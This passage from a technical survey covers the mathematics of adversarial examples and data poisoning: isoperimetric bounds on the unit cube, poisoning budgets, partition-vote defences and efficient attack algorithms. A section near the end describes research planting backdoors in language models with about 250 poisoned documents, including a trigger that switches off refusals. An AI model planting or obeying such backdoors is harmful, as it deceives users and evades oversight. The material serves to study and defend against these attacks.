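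The certificate only guarantees that the label stays the same, so the label may still be wrong. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes images harder to classify. Ford and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and tested them at the same noise level. Accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25.

### Learning robust classifiers from Gaussian inputs

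The isoperimetric inequality also gives a lower bound on the share of inputs near a decision boundary. For σ = 1, if a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs, the share of inputs within r of a point with the other label is at least 2Φ(r) − 1. Half-spaces attain this bound, which is about 0.8r for small r.

Lange and colleagues asked whether an algorithm can find classifiers that come close to such limits. They consider all classifiers for which, at every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within r of the boundary. For half-spaces and balls, K does not grow with the dimension n, while for general convex sets it can grow as fast as n^(1/4). Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy of the best classifier of this kind, but the classifier they returned might have a large share of inputs very close to its boundary.

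The new algorithm achieves an error rate within any chosen ε of the best and keeps the share of inputs within r of the boundary to at most a constant times Kr. It fits a polynomial with one extra coordinate that roughly represents distance to the boundary, and a condition on the polynomial's slopes limits how much its value can change between nearby points. The idea of the extra coordinate came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For Gaussian inputs, requiring robustness therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, and when Kr is at most of order ε, it also adds little to the running time of the best known non-robust methods.

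That running time is roughly n raised to the power K²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. With K = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponent is around 100, so the result shows what is possible in principle but does not provide a practical training method. The result also depends on the Gaussian assumption. Lange and colleagues point out that learning this class of classifiers can require exponentially many examples for arbitrary distributions.

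## Images as points in the unit cube

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. If each number is between 0 and 1, an image with n numbers is a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Shafahi and colleagues considered the cube more realistic than the sphere, because images do not lie on a sphere. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, so opposite corners of their cube are 55.4 apart in L2 distance, and two random points in it are typically 22.6 apart.

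The cube has no single family of sets that always expands least, as caps do on the sphere and half-spaces do in Gaussian space. The shape that expands least depends on the set's volume and on the distance, and in most cases nobody knows what it is. The Gaussian inequality still gives a useful bound.

### From Gaussian points to the cube

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Applying Φ to a standard normal variable gives a uniform variable between 0 and 1, so applying it to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian point gives a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of Φ is the normal density, which never exceeds 1/√(2π), about 0.40. The map therefore shrinks the difference between two points in each coordinate, and hence their L2 distance, by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.51.

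1. Take any set A in the cube, and let B be the set of Gaussian points that the map sends into A. The Gaussian probability of B equals the volume of A.
2. Expand B by √(2π)·ε. The map sends every point of this expansion to within ε of A.
3. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the expansion of B has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·ε).

The ε-expansion of A has at least this volume:

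vol(A_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(vol(A)) + √(2π)·ε).

Bobkov (2010), in *On Concentration of Measure on the Cube*, credits the argument to a 1976 paper by Tsirelson, Ibragimov and Sudakov. If the data are uniform on the cube and a classifier gets 1% of points wrong, the argument implies that at least 99% of points lie within Euclidean distance 1.86 of a misclassified point, in any dimension.

If A fills at least half of the cube, its expansion misses at most 1 − Φ(√(2π)·ε). The normal tail 1 − Φ(x) is at most exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)) for positive x, which gives the simpler limit

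exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

### How tight the inequality is

The inequality can be compared with two ways of cutting the cube in half. One cut is parallel to a face and separates images by a single colour value, while the other separates them by average brightness. The table gives the share of the cube farther than ε from one of the halves, with the brightness figures calculated for large n.

| ε | Cut parallel to a face | Cut by average brightness | Upper limit from the inequality |
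|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40.0% | 36.5% | 40.1% |
| 0.3 | 20.0% | 14.9% | 22.6% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The cut parallel to a face nearly reaches the limit for small distances. Hugo Hadwiger proved in 1972 that no set of volume one half starts to expand more slowly than the half-cube this cut produces. *On the Isoperimetric Profile of the Hypercube* (Glaudo, 2023) showed that at every other volume between 0 and 1, all sets start to expand faster than the inequality requires, by a margin that does not vanish as the dimension grows. This surprised Glaudo because the corresponding margin does vanish on high-dimensional spheres.

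Glaudo also proved that cuts parallel to a face remain optimal for volumes close enough to one half, but his proof left open whether this range of volumes shrinks to nothing as the dimension grows. Yu (2026) showed in *An explicit dimension-free isoperimetric plateau in the cube* that it does not, by proving that these cuts are optimal in every dimension for volumes within 6.25 × 10⁻¹² of one half.

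These results concern infinitesimal expansions. At larger distances, the brightness cut leaves more of the cube uncovered, and the uncovered share shrinks roughly like exp(−6ε²). The best possible constant in the exponent therefore lies between π and 6.

### A theorem for every classifier

The class-region argument for the sphere also works for the cube. If a classifier assigns a class's label to at most half of the cube, the safe members of that class lie in a set of volume at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), so they make up at most a fraction U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the class.

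A random member of the class is therefore misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The smallest possible U is 1, for a class that covers the whole cube evenly. With U = 1, the guarantee reaches 99% at ε = 0.95. That 99% includes misclassified images, which make up at least half of such a class because the region the classifier assigns to it fills at most half of the cube. A classifier can get every member right only if U is at least 2. The guarantee reaches 99% at ε = 1.04 when U is 2, and at ε = 2.24 when U is one million. In 3,072 dimensions, a change of length 1.04 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.019, or about 5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

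The guarantee becomes stronger when the label fills much less than half of the cube. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least one label fills no more than a thousandth of it. For a class with that label and U = 1,000, the simple formula gives 99% at a distance of 1.71. Starting the Gaussian calculation from the actual volume outside R reduces the distance to 0.47. Shafahi and colleagues note that L-infinity changes need this kind of refinement, because no coordinate can change by more than 1 and the simple formula guarantees little at such distances.

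### The exponent in the published theorem

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, but their proof gives π. The error is in the last step, which uses a tail formula with exp(−x²) instead of exp(−x²/2). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state the bound with π and note the correction in a footnote.

The brightness cut shows that the version with 2π is false. Suppose a class covers the whole cube evenly in 3,072 dimensions, and the classifier assigns the brighter half to that class. About 1.0 in ten million of the class's members are then correctly classified and lie a distance of more than 1.5 from the other half, but the formula with 2π allows at most 0.77 in ten million. The same paper's introduction uses π, as does Shafahi and colleagues' online summary, but the summary leaves ε out of the denominator, which makes its formula too strong for small changes.

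### Changing only a few values

An attacker may prefer to change a few coordinates by any amount instead of changing all of them slightly. The coordinates of a uniform point in the cube are independent, so Talagrand's inequality for product spaces applies. If a set fills at least half of the cube, at most 2·exp(−k²/n) of all points are more than k coordinate changes away from it. The same argument about leftover volume then guarantees a misclassification or an adversarial example within k changes with probability at least

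1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n).

For n = 3,072 and U = 1, this reaches 99% at k = 128, or about 4% of the values. A sharper formula in the appendix to Shafahi and colleagues' paper lowers k to 117. No formula that holds for every region filling half the cube could lower it below about 65. One such region contains the points with at least half of their coordinates below 0.5. Each change moves at most one coordinate across 0.5, so 99% of the cube lies within k changes of this region only once k reaches about 65, the same number that Harper's theorem gives for bits.

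With U = 1,000 the simple formula gives 194 changes, and with U = 1,000,000 it gives 243. The changed values stay between 0 and 1, so the result is always a valid image, but a single change can turn a black value white. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate the different attacks on a photograph that ResNet-50, a standard network, labels an Egyptian cat. The network labels it a traffic light after a sparse attack with 5,000 changes, and also after an attack with an L2 length of 10 that changes every value a little.

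### How much depends on U

As on the sphere, the required change grows slowly with U. In these examples, it only about doubled when U increased a million-fold. But restricting each coordinate modestly can raise U by far more than that. A class spread evenly over a box with sides of length s has density 1/sⁿ, which grows extremely fast as s falls below 1 when n is large. The next table uses n = 3,072 and ε = 10.

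| Side of the box | U | Upper limit on the safe share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| 0.95 | about 10⁶⁸ | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| 0.91 | about 10¹²⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.902 | about 10¹³⁸ | 23% |
| 0.90 | about 10¹⁴¹ | none |

If each colour value in a class is uniformly distributed between 0.05 and 0.95, the theorem gives no guarantee at ε = 10. A change of that length is already large for such a small image, since spreading it evenly alters every value by 0.18. At ε = 1, the guarantee disappears once the range of values is narrower than about 0.998.

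The class with side 0.90 still isn't safe, although the bound based on U fails even at distance 10. Shrinking and shifting the cube onto the box moves each coordinate by at most 0.1, so no point moves farther than 5.54. If other labels fill at least half of the cube, at least half of the class therefore lies within 5.54 of them. The box is a slightly smaller cube, so expanding that half by another 0.84 covers 99% of the class. At least 99% of the class is thus misclassified or within 6.4 of a different label.

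A class confined to a smaller box within the cube can be protected from adversarial changes. Suppose a class is spread evenly over the points whose coordinates are all below 0.5. A random point of the cube is about 11.3 from this box, so the points within 10 of the box fill only a tiny part of the cube. A classifier can give all of these points the class's label, so that no change of length 10 or less alters its output for any member of the class.

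The bound fails too early because U measures only the highest density, not where the class lies. A few unusual images can also distort U. If 1% of a class were exact copies of one blank image, U would be infinite, although the theorem could still apply to the other 99%.

Shafahi and colleagues also proved a weaker result that doesn't depend on U. If a class's region fills less than half of the cube but has a volume of at least ½·exp(−πε²), then at least one member of the class has an adversarial example within ε. The proof expands the class instead of the region outside R. Once the expansion fills more than half of the cube, it must contain a point with another label. At ε = √n, a box with sides of 0.043 is large enough, but √n is the length of the cube's diagonal, so a change of that length can turn any image into any other. As they note, meeting the condition doesn't imply that a small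 change is enough. At ε = 10 in 3,072 dimensions, the sides must again be about 0.90.

Real images have a high U because their neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, whereas most points in the cube look like random noise. Shafahi and colleagues suggested that more varied classes have a lower U and are therefore harder to defend. In their experiments, networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST digits enlarged to about the same number of values, with or without adversarial training. They did not measure U for either dataset, so their explanation remains a conjecture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later estimated the volumes of several real image classes, and with their estimates the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative.

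### Ways around the theorem

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several other reasons their theorems might not apply. One is that images may lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, for instance if a few hundred features determine all the pixels. Such a surface has no volume, so U is infinite. They suggest adding a little uniform noise to every pixel, which gives the class a positive volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images. Attackers and defenders often do something similar by taking a random step before searching.

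The noise makes U finite, but U can still be huge. Suppose that 1,000 of 3,072 coordinates vary evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest are fixed. Noise of up to 0.05 in either direction spreads each fixed coordinate over an interval of length 0.1, so U is about 10²⁰⁷². The guarantee then starts only at changes of length 39, while two random points in the cube are typically 22.6 apart. Adding noise therefore makes the theorem apply to data like this, but the resulting bound is not useful.

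A classifier could also answer "don't know" on most of the cube and reserve its labels for small regions around real images. Shafahi and colleagues accept that this can prevent wrong labels, but an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region and make the classifier much less useful. The theorem covers this attack if "don't know" is counted as another label. The harm depends on how the classifier is used. A door lock should refuse an altered photograph, but a car that can't identify a stop sign may still be dangerous.

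Shafahi and colleagues think that reducing the number of dimensions could also increase robustness, if it neither raises U much nor lowers accuracy. They consider preserving accuracy the harder condition to meet. A program can reduce the dimensions by compressing an image, rounding its values or passing it through an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs images from a shorter description.

However, the compression step and the classifier together assign a label to every point of the original cube. If the attacker can alter the original image, the theorem applies to the combined system with the original n and U. Compression may correct weaknesses of a particular network, but it can't remove a limit that holds for every classifier. The calculation changes only if the camera records fewer values, so that the attacker has fewer to alter. Shafahi and colleagues also report that attackers had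 already broken defences based on autoencoders.

Finally, the theorems prove only that a nearby adversarial example exists, not that an attacker can find it. Shafahi and colleagues concede that computational difficulty could prevent attacks in practice. A classifier's output might be almost flat around an image, which gives a search no direction to follow, or the attacker might not know how the classifier works. The record of earlier defences is discouraging, though, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had just broken a group of them, including several that only made the search harder.

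### When the nearby image is not an error

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the cube theorem as showing that adversarial examples are inevitable even for perfect classifiers. This is correct under the theorem's definition of an adversarial example, but the adversarial image may truly belong to another class. For example, suppose an image's true label is "bright" if its average pixel value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and each class is spread evenly over its half of the cube. Then U = 2, and a classifier that computes the average makes no mistakes.

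By the theorem, at least 99% of bright images lie within 1.04 of an image with the other label. In 3,072 dimensions the actual distance is about 0.74, which an attacker can cover by darkening every value by 0.013. The darkened image averages below 0.5 and the classifier correctly calls it dark, so it is not an adversarial example under the error-region definition of Diochnos and colleagues.

When sufficiently small changes never alter the true labels, as with photographs of cats and traffic lights, a perfect classifier is robust to those changes. The theorem then implies that U must be large enough to allow this robustness.

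## Poisoning attacks from concentration in the space of training sets

The attacks discussed so far alter the input to a trained classifier. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead alters some of the training examples. Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that concentration also makes learning algorithms vulnerable to poisoning. Talagrand's inequality for product distributions also covers training sets, so they needed no new inequality.

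### A training set as a single point

Suppose a learning algorithm receives m correctly labelled examples, drawn independently from the same distribution. The training set is one point with m coordinates, each of which is a labelled example. An attacker who may replace up to b examples can reach any training set within Hamming distance b. This space has dimension m, however many pixels each example has.

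If the algorithm is deterministic, each training set leads to exactly one classifier. Let F be the set of all training sets that produce a chosen bad outcome, such as an error rate above 5%. F corresponds to the error region in the argument about inputs, and its probability δ is the chance that training produces the bad outcome without any attack.

For any γ between 0 and 1, an attacker who may replace up to

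√(m·ln(1/(δγ)))

examples can make the bad outcome happen with probability at least 1 − γ. The proof takes three steps:

1. The attacker looks at the training set. If a member of F lies within distance b, the attacker replaces the examples that differ and hands over that member of F. Otherwise the attacker changes nothing.
2. The attack succeeds whenever the original training set lies in the b-expansion of F. By Talagrand's inequality, this has probability at least 1 − exp(−b²/m)/δ.
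3. With the budget above, exp(−b²/m) equals δγ, so the probability is at least 1 − γ.

The replacements are all correctly labelled, because F contains only correctly labelled training sets. A defender who checked every label would find nothing wrong. (The printed proof twice gives the probability of failure where it should give the probability of success, but the theorem is unaffected.)

The next table uses δ = γ = 0.01, so the attack raises the probability of the bad outcome from 1% to at least 99%. MNIST has 60,000 training images.

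| Training examples | Replacements | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 60,000 | 743 | 1.2% |
| 6 million | 7,434 | 0.12% |
| 1 billion | about 96,000 | 0.01% |

A hundred times as much data requires ten times as many replacements, so the share that the attacker has to control keeps falling.

With 60,000 training examples, no bound that holds for every learner could be lower than about 570 replacements. To see why, suppose that half of all examples have some feature, and that a learner fails when unusually few of its training examples have it. The bad training sets then behave like a Hamming ball of bit strings, which is the worst case in Harper's theorem. Other learners are much more fragile. A nearest-neighbour classifier's answer on a given input depends on a single training example, so one replacement may be enough to change it.

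The theorem shows that an attacker can make a bad outcome likely, but not how bad that outcome will be. Suppose training usually produces an error rate of about 4.5%, and one training set in a hundred produces more than 5%. With 743 replacements, the attacker can almost guarantee an error rate above 5%, but it may be only just above. A worse outcome has a smaller natural probability, δ, so the budget is larger. If an error rate above 50% has a natural probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the budget rises to 3,754 examples, or 6.3% of the training set. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, therefore see no conflict between the attack and defences that keep the overall error rate low on poisoned data. Such defences limit the size of the error, whereas the attack raises the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as the error rate exceeding 5%.

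### One chosen input

The bad outcome can be any yes-or-no property of the classifier. In a targeted attack on a single input x, F contains the training sets whose classifier mislabels x. If 1% of training sets of size 60,000 are in F, then 743 replacements raise the probability of mislabeling x to at least 99%. If only one training set in a million is in F, 1,051 replacements are enough.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also consider an attacker who always moves to the nearest member of F, however far away it is. The bad outcome then always happens, and the earlier bound on the average distance to a set limits the average number of replacements to

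√(m·ln(1/δ)/2).

For m = 60,000 and δ = 1%, this is 372. Some training sets need more, but at most 1% need more than 743. The published bound for a chosen input does not divide by 2, although the same proof allows it.

### What the attacker has to know

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the true labels, sees the whole training set before changing anything, and has unlimited computing power to search for the nearest bad training set. Later attacks run in polynomial time with similar budgets. The theorem also assumes that the training examples are independent, which is doubtful for data such as web pages that share copied text.

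The learner has to be deterministic because an attacker can't influence random choices through the data. If a learner mislabels x in 1% of its runs on every possible training set, replacing examples can't change that rate. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds for a randomised learner if the bad event is defined on the training data. One such event is that the learner would mislabel x in more than half of its runs on the given training set. The theorem also covers a neural network trained with a fixed random seed, if the attacker knows the seed.

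### Attackers who cannot choose which examples to change

Earlier work gave the attacker less freedom. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes p-tampering attacks, in which examples arrive one at a time and the attacker can replace each one with independent probability p. The replacements must be correctly labelled, and the attacker doesn't know which examples will come later. If the bad outcome already has some fixed probability, such an attack can increase that probability by an amount proportional to p. Under this guarantee, raising the probability to 50% therefore requires tampering with a fixed share of the training set, however large the set is.

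The guarantee is weak because a learner's failure may depend on only a few examples. With 60,000 examples and p = 1.24%, the attacker can replace 743 of them on average. If failure depends only on the first example, the attacker controls that example with probability 1.24%, and the probability of failure rises from 1% to about 2.2%. An attacker who can choose which examples to replace needs to replace only the first one to cause failure.

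Random positions are much more useful to an attacker when failure depends equally on many examples. If the earlier learner that fails when too few examples have some feature has a natural failure probability of 1%, a p-tampering attacker raises this to about 76% by replacing examples that have the feature with ones that lack it. Making 743 replacements in chosen positions raises it to more than 99%.

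The same reasoning applies when several providers supply the data, such as hospitals that pool their records. If their contributions are independent, each counts as one coordinate, and the number of providers replaces m. For δ = γ = 0.01 and 1,000 providers, an attacker who sees all the data and can rewrite the contributions of any 96 providers succeeds with probability at least 99%. With ten providers, the formula gives 9.6, so the result is almost trivial because the attacker may need to rewrite nearly every contribution. If the attacker instead controls each provider with independent probability p, the attack is p-tampering again, and the guaranteed gain is only proportional to p.

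Etesami and colleagues proved a version in which each contribution may depend on earlier ones. They studied coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send one message in turn and the messages together determine a single bit. Even if the bit is rarely 1, an attacker can almost always force it to be 1 by replacing about √n messages, up to a logarithmic factor. The attacker sees each message before deciding whether to replace it. Their setting is cryptographic, but training on data from a sequence of providers has the same form if the outcome of interest is a single yes or no.

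### Defences that divide the data and vote

The budget in the theorem depends on the natural failure probability δ. If δ shrinks exponentially with the training set size m, say as exp(−cm) for a constant c, the budget is at least √c·m. This is a fixed share of the data, so the attacker no longer benefits from larger training sets.

A learner can achieve such a small δ by taking a vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts with a hash function, which assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. They train a separate classifier on each part and output the most common answer. Adding or removing an example affects only one part and therefore at most one vote. Each input therefore has a certificate, a number of insertions and deletions that cannot change its label. The certificate is about half of the winning label's lead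 over the runner-up, so it is at most k/2.

Suppose a task has two labels and the 60,000 examples are split at random into 3,000 parts of 20, with one classifier trained on each part. If each classifier mislabels a certain input with probability 20%, about 600 of the votes will be wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least 1,500 votes are, which has a probability below 10⁻²³⁴. At this failure probability, the theorem's budget is more than 5,700 examples, or nearly 10% of the training set. Doubling the data while keeping the parts the same size would double the number of votes and raise the budget to at least 11,400 examples.

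Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST show the drawback of training on such small parts. For each certificate in the table, at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified against up to that many insertions and deletions.

| Parts | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |

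Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a certificate of 509 covers 254 replacements. The theorem's figure of 743 is an upper limit on what an attacker needs when the failure probability is 1%, and 254 is a lower limit for particular images, so the two are compatible.

The defence works less well when a classifier needs more data. On CIFAR-10, 50 parts gave a median certificate of 9 and an accuracy of 70.2%. With 1,000 parts the accuracy fell to 44.5%, so fewer than half of the images could be certified at all. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example in several classifiers. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods would be within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual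 classifiers learn from as little data as possible.

Voting still mislabels an input almost every time, with or without an attacker, if most of the individual classifiers tend to mislabel it. An average error rate of 1% can mean that every input fails on 1% of training sets, in which case the theorem makes every input vulnerable to a targeted attack. It can also mean that 1% of inputs always fail and the rest almost never do. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) make the related point that earlier attacks increase the error on a chosen input but don't show what share of inputs is vulnerable.

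### The best possible error under targeted poisoning

Hanneke and colleagues studied poisoning in tasks where some classifier in a known class makes no errors. Their attacker knows which random test input the learner will have to classify and can replace a share η of the training examples, with wrong labels if desired. They showed that the best achievable error rate is within a constant factor of ηd, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

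The upper bound comes from another vote:

1. Split the m examples into about 7ηm parts of about 1/(7η) examples each. The attacker can alter at most a sixth of the parts.
2. A suitable algorithm, trained on one unaltered part, has an error rate of at most 7ηd. This is therefore also the average share of wrong votes before the attack.
3. By Markov's inequality, a sixth or more of the votes are wrong with probability at most 42ηd. Otherwise, fewer than a third are wrong even after the attack, and the majority is right.

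The lower bound uses a task with many rare inputs. Each input appears so few times in the training set that the attacker can relabel every copy of the target, which leaves the learner with no reliable information about the target's label.

This learner can withstand an attack in which the number of replacements grows like √m. With a billion examples, a class with d = 10, and the 96,000 replacements in the earlier table, the share η is about 0.0096%, and the attack succeeds on at most 4% of random test inputs. The poisoning theorem also applies to this learner, because it is deterministic. If the learner had a natural failure probability of 1% or more on an input, 96,000 replacements would make it fail on that input at least 99% of the time. Therefore, at most about 4% of inputs can be that unreliable, and the theorem requires more replacements for the rest.

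The result is different when labels are noisy. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to a coin with an unknown bias, where the learner sees m tosses and has to predict one more. The attacker knows the outcome of that extra toss and can change some of the m tosses. A sensible learner predicts 0 if the coin always lands on 0, and 1 if it always lands on 1. The probability of predicting 1 changes continuously with the bias, so for some bias it is exactly one half. At that bias, each prediction comes from half of the space of toss sequences, measured by probability, and by Talagrand's inequality nearly every sequence is close to both halves. With 60,000 tosses, 838 changes can make a deterministic learner wrong with probability above 99.99%. Without an attacker, someone who knew the bias would be wrong at most half of the time.

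Randomised learners can avoid this. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that the most an attacker can add to the lowest possible error rate is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For the coin, the learner picks about 1/η tosses at random and predicts the majority. If η is 1%, it picks 100 tosses, of which the attacker has altered one on average. For a fair coin, the number of ones in such a sample typically differs from 50 by about four, so one change rarely affects the prediction.

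Chornomaz and colleagues obtained the same error guarantee even when the attacker knows the learner's random choices. Once those choices are fixed, the learner is deterministic, and the attacker can again defeat it at some bias of the coin. But the coin's true bias was fixed before the learner made its random choices, so it is seldom the bias at which the attack works.

### Backdoors in language models

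In experiments on language models, poisoning attacks have succeeded with far fewer examples than the theorem's formula would suggest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens (word fragments). A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

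Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text in proportion to model size. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest, so under a √m rule the attacker would have needed between four and five times as many documents to poison it.

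The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit on the budget and concerns a different kind of attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues take a failure that sometimes happens on clean data and make it common, using examples that could have occurred naturally. Clean text would practically never teach a model to produce gibberish after an arbitrary phrase, so δ is essentially zero and the theorem gives the attacker no guarantee. The backdoor attack works because the attacker can put anything in the documents and later insert the trigger into the model's input. It doesn't require seeing the rest of the training data or searching for a nearby bad training set.

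Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

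*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partition defences also cover backdoors, provided that the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. But a certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so protection against 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 separately trained models. Splitting the largest training set in the experiment, 260 billion tokens, into 500 parts would leave each model with about 520 million tokens.

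## Whether an efficient algorithm can find the nearby errors

None of the existence theorems so far gives an attacker a practical way to find a nearby error or a bad training set. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 bits to flip in a string of 1,000, so trying them all is infeasible.

Cryptography depends on the gap between a solution existing and an attacker being able to find it efficiently. If a short key encrypts a much longer message, an attacker with unlimited time can try every key, but a good cipher keeps the message safe from anyone with realistic computing power. A classifier might likewise be safe in practice even though almost every input is close to an error.

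Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that an efficient algorithm can find the nearby errors when inputs have independent coordinates and distance is measured in Hamming distance, provided the error rate is not very small. Their algorithm moves nearly every input into the error region by changing about √n of its n coordinates. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. They call the existence of such an algorithm computational concentration of measure.

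### Biasing a majority vote

The idea comes from research on coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties jointly produce one random bit. In the simplest protocol, each party announces a random bit and the result is the majority bit. An attacker who wants the result to be 1 takes control of some of the parties.

Suppose there are 1,001 parties, and the attacker sees each bit before it goes out and can replace it. As in the earlier example with 1,000 bits, 37 changes are enough for a majority of ones 99% of the time. An attacker who has to pick the parties before seeing their bits needs about 71, because half of those parties would have announced a 1 anyway.

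Ben-Or and Linial showed in 1985 that a majority vote among n parties withstands on the order of √n corrupted parties, and conjectured that no protocol does better, according to *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (Goldwasser, Tauman Kalai and Park, 2015). Haitner and Karidi-Heller proved the conjecture up to logarithmic factors, even for protocols in which each party speaks many times, in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020).

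This applies to a classifier if each coordinate of the input is one party's message and the result is 1 when the classifier mislabels the input. The attacker then needs to force a 1 in particular, which is not always possible without seeing the messages first. In an example from Haitner and Karidi-Heller, each of n parties announces 0 with probability 1/n, and the result is 1 only if nobody announces 0, which happens 37% of the time. An attacker who takes control of half the parties before they speak can raise that only to 61%. An attacker who sees the messages first just has to replace the zeros, and more than 99% of the time there are at most four. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced this stronger attacker and proved that no single-round protocol withstands many more than √n such replacements. An attacker who alters a classifier's input has the same advantage, because they can read the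 original input before changing it.

### Deciding one coordinate at a time

In a majority vote, a 1 always helps the attacker. An arbitrary error region has no such rule, so Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's algorithm estimates which values help. Let p be the chance of ending in the error region if the remaining coordinates are random. At the start, p is the error rate μ. The algorithm estimates p by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times and counting the errors. It then goes through the coordinates in order:

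1. If some value of the coordinate would raise p by at least a threshold τ, use the best value found.
2. Otherwise, if the input's own value would lower p by τ or more, replace it with the best value found.
3. Otherwise, leave the coordinate alone.

After the last coordinate, p is either 1 or 0. If the estimates are exact, the replacements never lower p, so the attack fails only if the untouched coordinates lower p to 0. Each untouched coordinate changes p by less than τ, and on average they do not lower it. Azuma's inequality bounds sums of small steps like these, and it implies that the attack fails with probability at most exp(−μ²/(2nτ²)).

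The number of replacements is also limited. Each one gains at least τ compared with leaving the coordinate alone, and p can rise by only 1 − μ in total, so the average number is at most (1 − μ)/τ. With a suitable τ, and with an allowance for errors in the estimates, the average number of changes needed to reach an adversarial risk of ρ is at most

(2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

For 1,000 coordinates and a classifier that errs half of the time, this gives 291 changes for a risk of 99%. At an error rate of 1% it gives about 14,600, which is useless because there are only 1,000 coordinates to change. At that error rate, the formula gives fewer changes than coordinates only when there are more than about 212,000 coordinates.

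The same algorithm can carry out poisoning attacks, with training examples as the coordinates. Unlike the attacker in the existence proof, it decides whether to change each example as it arrives, but it also uses only correct labels. However, each random completion is now a full training set, so checking whether it leads to the bad outcome requires training a classifier on it.

### Closing the gap for rare errors

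The first algorithm's weakness is its fixed threshold, τ. At 1% error and 1,000 coordinates, τ has to be about 0.0001, because with a larger τ the untouched coordinates could easily reduce the small initial chance to zero. The algorithm then makes a change to raise p from 1% to 1.01%, and later wastes its budget on changes that only raise it from 50% to 50.01%.

Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring gains as ratios. Their algorithm intervenes if it can multiply p by at least e^λ, or if keeping the input's own value would divide p by at least that much. In the example, e^λ is about 1.10, so the algorithm intervenes if it can raise p from 1% to at least 1.1%, or from 50% to at least 55%.

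To count the changes, they follow the logarithm of p, which has to climb from ln μ to 0. Each change gains at least λ, while an untouched coordinate loses at most λ²/2 on average. The average number of changes is therefore at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. The best choice of λ makes this

√(2n·ln(1/μ)),

which is exactly twice the bound that McDiarmid's inequality gives for the average distance to an error. The table compares the guarantees for an error rate of 1%. The figures for the first algorithm are for reaching an error from 99% of inputs.

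| Average number of changes | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest error (existence bound) | 48 | 1,517 |
| Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's algorithm | no useful bound | 460,000 |
| Etesami and colleagues' algorithm | 96 | 3,035 |

If p becomes extremely small during the attack, random sampling can no longer estimate it and the algorithm stops. Etesami and colleagues show that this rarely happens. For an attack that must succeed on all but a fraction δ of inputs, they prove an upper bound of order √(n·ln(1/(μδ))) on the number of changes, which matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor.

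### What the attacker has to query

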